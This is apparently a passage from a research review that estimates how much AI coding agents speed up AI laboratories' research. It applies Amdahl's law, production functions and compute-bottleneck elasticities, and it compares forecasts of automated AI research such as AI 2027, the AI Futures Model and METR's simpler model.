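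Research can also keep speeding up without a new model. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Greenblatt estimated the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic to be about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by April, and attributed the rise to better tools, changed habits and wider use as well as better models. If a laboratory stopped training new models, its researchers might continue to speed up for months while its benchmark scores stayed the same.

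How long the lag appears to be depends on which outcome is measured. In its social science trial, Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free use of Claude Code for two months. Six months into the trial, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than the researchers without free access, but had not submitted or posted more papers. The additional projects may still lead to more papers, since research often takes longer than six months to write up. Or the agent may have made projects easier to start but no easier to finish.

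## How far faster researchers speed up a laboratory

Even after a laboratory has fully adopted its agents, they speed up only part of the work, and the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall effect. If agents make a share f of the work g times as fast:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / g)

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time. If agents make her coding ten times as fast, she gets through her work 1.82 times as fast. If coding took no time, she would still be only twice as fast, because the other half of the job would remain.

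| Share of the work that agents speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once agents are fast, a laboratory gains more by giving them a larger share of the work than by making them faster still. Much of the work left to researchers is judgement, and Anthropic has tested whether Claude could do some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

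Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have chosen better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A researcher could use such a model for second opinions, but she would lose a lot by leaving every decision to it.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. If code takes little time to write, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best, and her output can then rise by more than the law predicts.

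### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years before 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

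Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in July 2026 what this increase might imply for researcher uplift. He used a production function, a formula that relates the amount produced to the inputs. The simplest common kind is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he assumes that AI does not help with the rest of the job. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else:

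researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This is above the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets for the same split of time. The law assumes that code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work. If coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that extra code can replace some of the other work, or that much of the extra code contributes little to research. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which favours the first explanation.

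He then allowed code to replace other work more or less easily. With an elasticity of substitution ε, and coding g times as fast as before:

researcher uplift = (β × g^(ε − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 / (ε − 1))

increase in code = g^ε / (researcher uplift)^(ε − 1)

Cunningham used the first formula for time savings. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but the increase in code is 8, so Kwa could solve the two equations for g and the uplift at each value of ε.

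| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed with AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time on it as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in a sixth of their time, they must be coding 23 times as fast, and they can use the hours they save for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because Anthropic's staff would be spending almost no time on code.

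The close agreement is partly luck. If code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, a small change in ε near 1 has no effect on the uplift, and Anthropic's increase happens to be close to that. If code output had risen 64-fold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.8 to 17. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, so the results of Kwa's method may soon become more sensitive to the choice of elasticity.

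The Cobb-Douglas estimate is sensitive to β. It falls to 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and rises to 4.3 if they spent 70%.

### Verbose and barely useful code

So far, every new line of code has counted as much as a line written before 2025. Kwa first corrects for the likelihood that AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a throwaway script, more than high-stakes code, such as code that an expensive training run depends on. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. This lowers the estimated researcher uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of their coding time researchers used to spend on low-stakes code.

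AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83 sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise in output by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code, which implies an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models did not seem much wordier, so verbosity cannot explain most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8.

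Some of the new code is for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, such as completely redoing a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa argues that such code must have some value. If AI speeds up writing it by a factor of less than 25, and people still choose to write it, then it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that takes as long to write by hand. This holds only if people choose well, and Kwa concedes that researchers may also write more code because it has become fun.

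Other considerations raise the estimate. For example, if AI makes the rest of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the simple calculation gives 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa weighs all these considerations and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone.

Kwa says the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one measure. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, assuming AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55.

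Anthropic's count also covers everyone who merges code, including people who build products. If product code grew fastest, the uplift for researchers would be smaller. Kwa's argument still makes an uplift close to 1 hard to believe, because nearly all of the extra code would have to be worthless. However, Anthropic has not published data that could distinguish an uplift of 1.5 from one of 3.

### Computing power and experiment time

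If researchers work 2.83 times as fast, the laboratory's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments still need chips and time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and that training each new generation of models could take months. If a laboratory spends a month preparing a training run that lasts three months, halving the preparation time shortens the cycle from four months to three and a half.

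Agents also use chips that could be running experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so it is unknown how much computing this took from experiments.

Some researchers think computing power matters more than staff. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be about five times faster with ten times the computing power. Ten to the power 0.7 is about 5, so this guess implies an exponent of 0.7 on computing power. If doubling both computing power and staff doubles the pace, the exponent on staff is only 0.3.

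Greenblatt's rule, labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, gives labour more weight. Kwa applied it to his simplest estimate, with computing power unchanged:

research speedup = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

The speedup would be 1.37 with the Gemini researcher's exponents and 2.07 with a labour exponent of 0.7, the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt intends his rule for increases of less than about 30-fold in either input and warns that the relationship might be quite different for larger increases.

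Kwa uses the research speedup of 1.77 to explain why Anthropic could have a researcher uplift above 2 and still report that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace. By the same rule, doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of 3.5. But Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of capability progress. If research accounts for two-thirds of that progress, as Greenblatt assumes, a research speedup of 1.77 would raise the pace by a factor of only 1.51.

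Growth in computing power can also make research much faster, but that speedup doesn't count towards the threshold. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would run 5.1 times as fast as before, and AI's help would account for only a factor of 2.

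Greenblatt's exponent for labour applies to researchers who do everything faster. Adding researchers helps less, and running many copies of an agent is often more like adding researchers than speeding them up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second research team may only repeat what the first has found, whereas a second identical factory doubles production. A laboratory that starts a thousand agents needs a thousand different things worth trying, and some depend on the results of others.

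Amdahl's law can also apply to the software that researchers improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that each use computing power, only one of which agents can improve. If each process uses half of the computing power for training, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.82 times as efficient. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while agents improve the parts that are easy to check, then slows when the other parts become the bottleneck.

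### Whether labour can replace computing power

Greenblatt's exponents are based on judgement. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the only published attempt to measure how easily labour and computing power replace each other in AI laboratories, and they got two contradictory answers. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

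They reasoned that a laboratory reveals the elasticity through what it buys. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power can easily replace labour, laboratories should have responded by buying a great deal more computing power per employee. If the two have to go together, the ratio should have barely moved. In a laboratory that minimises its costs:

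ln(research computing / staff) = ε × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated ε, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. An elasticity above 1 means the two inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory with far more labour could keep speeding up without adding chips.

Their other calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest models grew so much over the same decade that an experiment close to their size needed far more computing. Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by the computing used to train the laboratory's main models, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This method gave an estimate for ε of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their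 model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

Better statistics on the same data would not settle which estimate is right. Laboratories rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every laboratory in every year. This assumption holds each laboratory's number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the decade, although the second calculation is meant to measure how laboratories varied that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

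The first calculation rests on somewhat better data but has a different problem. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of the main models should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. A different method of pricing computing also lowers the estimate from above 1 to 0.89. Both calculations use headcounts that include sales and operations staff, and wages that often come from job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

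The elasticity matters much more for large increases in labour than for small ones. The next table shows how much research speeds up when labour increases but the stock of chips stays fixed, assuming the two inputs have equal weight and neither is in surplus at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 2.83 times the labour | 30 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
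| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.5 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.8 | 11.7 | No limit |

For an uplift of the size Kwa estimated, any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58 gives a speedup between 1.5 and 1.8. Only an elasticity close to zero would change the speedup much. For a laboratory with 30 times its present labour, which could happen if agents took over most research, the same elasticities give speedups from 1.9 to 11.7. Researchers will therefore learn little from today's modest gains about how strongly computing power would limit much larger ones.

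### The case for strong bottlenecks and the replies

Forecasters lack good data from AI laboratories, so they argue from other industries and from how experiments work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that bottlenecks are strong. They start from an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research is similar, they argue, a feedback loop driven by software alone would die out before improving efficiency tenfold.

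They also note that, among the fields of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. That suggests experiments matter, though they accept that it doesn't show whether labour could replace experiments. Finally, they note that researchers have been automating their own work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and recently AI coding tools, but science has not accelerated dramatically. They acknowledge that this concerns the balance between different research tasks more than the balance between labour and computing power. They describe all of this evidence as low in quality but think it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a runaway loop.

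In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson questions whether factories are a useful guide. Studies of manufacturing usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, but forecasters apply the results to increases of a thousandfold or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, economists find elasticities closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs.

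Davidson's more important argument is that researchers can get more out of each chip. With abundant labour, a laboratory could run smaller experiments, design them more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea at a thousandth of the scale. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same number of chips.

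Better selection of ideas alone could have a large effect. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and each test uses all the laboratory's chips for a week. The laboratory finds about two and a half good ideas a year. If researchers had time to examine every idea closely and could discard half of the bad ones without testing them, about one in ten of the remaining ideas would work, and the laboratory would find five a year with the same chips. If they could also judge each idea halfway through its test, it would find ten. The gains stop when every test is as short as it can be and every idea tested is good, but most laboratories are probably far from that point.

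Small experiments help only if their results hold for large models. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, calls this a key question in the debate. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. A laboratory that tested those changes only on small models could wrongly discard them.

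In small experiments, Anthropic had Claude agents investigate how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic trains for actual use.

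Davidson answers that if near-frontier experiments were essential, AI progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers also grew quickly, which may have made up for the lost experiments.

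Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine a laboratory with the same total computing power as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The comparison suggests that labour matters, but a bottleneck can make the loss from removing labour larger than the gain from adding it. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, a laboratory with a tenth of the labour would work at about a quarter of the normal pace, while one with ten times the labour would work at only 2.4 times the normal pace.

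The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and Erdil and Barnett do not rule out a value of 1 or more. Davidson also expects computing power to limit progress eventually. He gives only a 10–40% chance that automated research could improve software efficiency 100,000-fold within a year without more chips.

### One benchmark gain, many speedups

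The earlier delegation example shows how much these disagreements widen the range of forecasts from a single benchmark result. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours did not speed up an eight-hour task at all, and one with a horizon of 128 hours made it 3.7 times as fast, provided the researcher caught every failure. Suppose a new generation of models brings exactly this gain, all of the laboratory's coding consists of such tasks, and coding used to take half of its researchers' time.

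Their uplift depends first on how easily code replaces other work. It is 1.57 if code and other work must stay in proportion, as in Amdahl's law, 1.92 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and 2.35 if it is 2. The table shows the resulting research speedup in each case.

| How research depends on labour and computing power | Uplift of 1.57 | Uplift of 1.92 | Uplift of 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
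| Experiments set the pace entirely (elasticity of 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.3, as the Gemini researcher's guess implies | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Same elasticity as in manufacturing (0.7), equal weights | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55, Greenblatt's best guess | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.7, Greenblatt's higher value | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.82 |

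The same rise in the horizon speeds up research by anywhere from 0% to 82%, depending on the case. The history of the past decade makes the top row unlikely, but the range without it is still 15% to 82%. If research accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in models, capability progress would then be 10% to 55% faster.

All of these figures start from the same 3.7-fold gain in coding speed, so a more accurate benchmark would not bring them closer together. A forecaster could narrow the range by learning how a laboratory's researchers divide their time and how long their experiments wait for chips.

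## Estimates of research speedup calculated from benchmark scores

Several forecasters have calculated research speedups from benchmark scores. They extrapolate some measure of capability, then use a formula to convert each level of capability into a research speedup. They had almost no measured speedups to fit the formula to, so they chose most of its values by judgement.

### The AI 2027 forecast

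In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. With a superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

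Lifland gave most weight to a method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date when agents saturate METR's RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and set saturation at an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best agent at the time scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 in 2026.

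They then listed what an agent with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of AI progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table shows the medians.

| What the agent still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
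| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working cheaply and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Some of these figures rest on trends in horizons and prices, but others combine several guesses. For vague goals, Lifland guessed that losing automatic feedback would delay agents by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, then reduced it because agents would already have learned much of the skill on large coding projects. This gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

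Speedup comes in at the last step, because AI that helps with research shortens the remaining months. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithms improve 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024, and that agents able to saturate RE-Bench would be about twice as useful. He and Lifland therefore assumed that algorithms would improve 5–60% faster at saturation than in 2024. For the arrival of the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median was 5.5 times the 2024 rate and Lifland's was 8.5, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40. Between the two points, the speedup rises exponentially:

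speedup = a × (b / a)^(share of the gaps closed)

If the speedup is 1.2 at saturation (a) and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives (b), algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast as in 2024 once agents have closed half the gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress at that point is 2.1 times as fast as in 2024.

By this formula, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 21 months, or 31 if b were 2.5 and 14 if b were 40. The forecast date therefore varies by about 17 months depending on a speedup that nobody had observed, and would do so even if we knew exactly when agents would saturate RE-Bench.

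### Criticism of the AI 2027 forecast

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the simulation's code published a critique. He found that the simulation did not directly use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead entered their own ranges for the saturation date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

The critic objected mainly to how the growth of time horizons was modeled. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The critic also fitted two curves to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030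 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

He then ran the speedup formula backwards from 2025. It implied that research had accelerated far more since 2022 than the 3–30% Jurkovic attributed to AI. This objection concerns the link between capability and speedup, so better benchmark data would not resolve it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic $500. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and called their forecast the least bad one available. They argued that they could not both check every part against data and include every factor they thought mattered. When another reader suggested that they had tuned the details to support their intuitions, Lifland said he had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of freely chosen values was a reason to distrust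 the forecast.

FutureSearch's results support the criticism that the forecast depended mainly on judgement. Using the same method with its own estimates, FutureSearch got a median arrival year of 2032 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

The choice of formula also affected the forecast. The first version implied that a lasting doubling of research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, even as ideas became harder to find. Correcting this in May 2025 delayed Lifland's median by about eight months. Together with other changes, the correction moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030.

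### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the list of gaps with METR's time horizon. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecaster chooses the time horizon this AI would need, then extends the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it. Effective compute combines a model's training computation with the efficiency of its algorithms. A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. This curve must match the forecaster's estimate of today's coding uplift and reach 100% at the level of effective compute estimated for the automated coder. The model then combines the resulting coding labour with computing power for experiments and with "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments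 and learning from them.

Benchmark scores place a model on the time horizon trend, but they can't establish how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo asked, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" Lifland's median estimate was more than a century. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that only some of its values came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

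With Lifland's median values, the new formula gave December 2031 as the arrival date of the superhuman coder. The simpler of the two AI 2027 methods, which extrapolated only the horizon, had given January 2027. The forecasters attributed the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less benefit from AI help before the superhuman coder, including diminishing returns | 2 years |
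| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

Only the first row is mainly about benchmark scores. The second and fourth rows, which together account for three of the five years, concern how much AI labour speeds up progress. The AI 2027 calculation had overestimated how much AI would help along the way, partly because of a bug in how it interpolated the speedup between present-day AI and the superhuman coder.

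In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Measured horizons were growing faster than he had expected, so he cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed how he interpreted the scores, lowering the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

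By August the group had lost some confidence in horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder. They gave the most weight to a new method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

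uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t / doubling time)

Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2 and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, which would take 21 months to reach, in about May 2028. If the present uplift were 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take 44 months. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, it would take 13 months.

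The doubling time also came largely from staff surveys. In September 2025, Anthropic employees reported a median uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, the mean for Mythos Preview was 4. Taken literally, these figures give a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who sensed slower growth.

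The effect of staff bias on the doubling time depends on the kind of bias. The forecasters argued that it would not matter much unless it had grown, but if staff had overstated their speed by 20% in both surveys, the true uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the doubling time would be 1.2 months instead of two. The surveys also covered different groups, since the September respondents came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code.

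Forecasts based on horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But the three methods are not fully independent, because the same people decided what horizon, uplift and revenue an automated coder would imply, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift formula before choosing his own values for it.

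### METR's simpler model

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, METR, 2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa left out time horizons. He objected that a single assumption, whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

He starts instead from f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. He assumes that AI does these tasks so fast that they never hold up the rest, so Amdahl's law gives:

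labour uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, for an uplift of 1.33 to 2. The share then follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly better AI takes over more of them. Going from 50% to 73% takes somewhere between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute, depending on v. The last equation turns labour into progress:

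growth rate of software efficiency = (staff / (1 − f))^α × (computing power)^ζ / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β makes further gains harder as software improves. Kwa set α between about 0.1 and 0.35, lower than Greenblatt's 0.55, because Kwa's labour uplift is equivalent to adding researchers rather than making them faster. If α is 0.2, raising f from 50% to 99% multiplies the labour uplift by 50 but research by only 2.2.

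In Kwa's median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032. He described the inputs as educated guesses, taken from other forecasts and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the project. He wanted to test the equations on data from before 2026, but AI had automated too little research before 2025 for this to work.

A forecast that leaves out benchmarks avoids the question of what a horizon means, but it requires someone to measure the present uplift. In February, members of the AI Futures Project doubted that uplift would give much narrower forecasts than horizons, because so little was known about its level or trend, though six months later they preferred uplift themselves. They also thought in February that the simulations gave too high a probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the output.

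### What forecasters thought a score would prove

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how much a benchmark result would change their forecasts of AI acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes this pilot, which included 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions). Participants estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning a two-year period in which effective compute grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

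| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups agreed that they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks. Many already expected such scores by 2027, so seeing them would not change their forecasts much. Suppose an expert gives a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, is 90% sure that agents will pass human level on RE-Bench, and believes that the acceleration is impossible unless they do. If they pass, she should raise her estimate only to 22%. One participant also doubted that RE-Bench measured novelty and open-ended planning.

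Conditional on AI succeeding at month-long projects, the superforecasters' median forecast more than doubled, bringing it close to the experts' median, which hardly changed. METR saw this as partial support for the idea that longer horizons predict the ability to automate research. The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They therefore gave more weight to a judgement about the whole job than to success on any set of tasks. METR considers the results only suggestive because the study had 18 participants, whose forecasts sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

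### Predictions for 2026 and later estimates

Forecasts of scores have been fairly accurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but there was no large jump.

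Late that year, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. METR measured 27 hours on its new tasks, which is within that range.

Estimates of speedup are harder to grade because the outcomes they are compared with are mostly estimates too. Anthropic expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance by early 2027, and worked out how fast engineering would have to speed up along the way for this to happen.

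| Date | Engineering speedup needed for Anthropic's forecast | Estimates of the actual speedup |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Somewhat lower (Greenblatt) |
| March to April 2026 | 1.8 | 1.6 for engineering (Greenblatt) |
| June to September 2026 | Almost 3, rising to 5 | 2 for coding (Kokotajlo), 1.7 for all research labour (Greenblatt) |

The estimates stayed close to the path until the spring and then fell well behind it. Greenblatt himself had expected an engineering speedup of about 2 by early 2027, which may prove too low. His estimate rose from 1.4 to 1.6 between January and April 2026, and if the part above 1 kept growing by half every three months, the speedup would reach 3 by January 2027. But he made both the forecast and the estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

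Even a correct figure for the speedup in engineering is much higher than the speedup in AI progress as a whole. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put the overall speedup at only 1.15 to 1.2 times in April.

Dario Amodei's predictions about code show that a forecast of automation can be fairly accurate and still reveal little about speed. He expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so he was too early, but not by many years. Yet in late 2025, when AI already wrote a large share of the code, Anthropic employees reported working only 20–40% faster.

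Greenblatt also raised his probability of full automation of research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% after agents began to finish very large software projects that a program could check (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). He had underestimated what agents could do on checkable work, so his error was closer to one about scores than about speedup.

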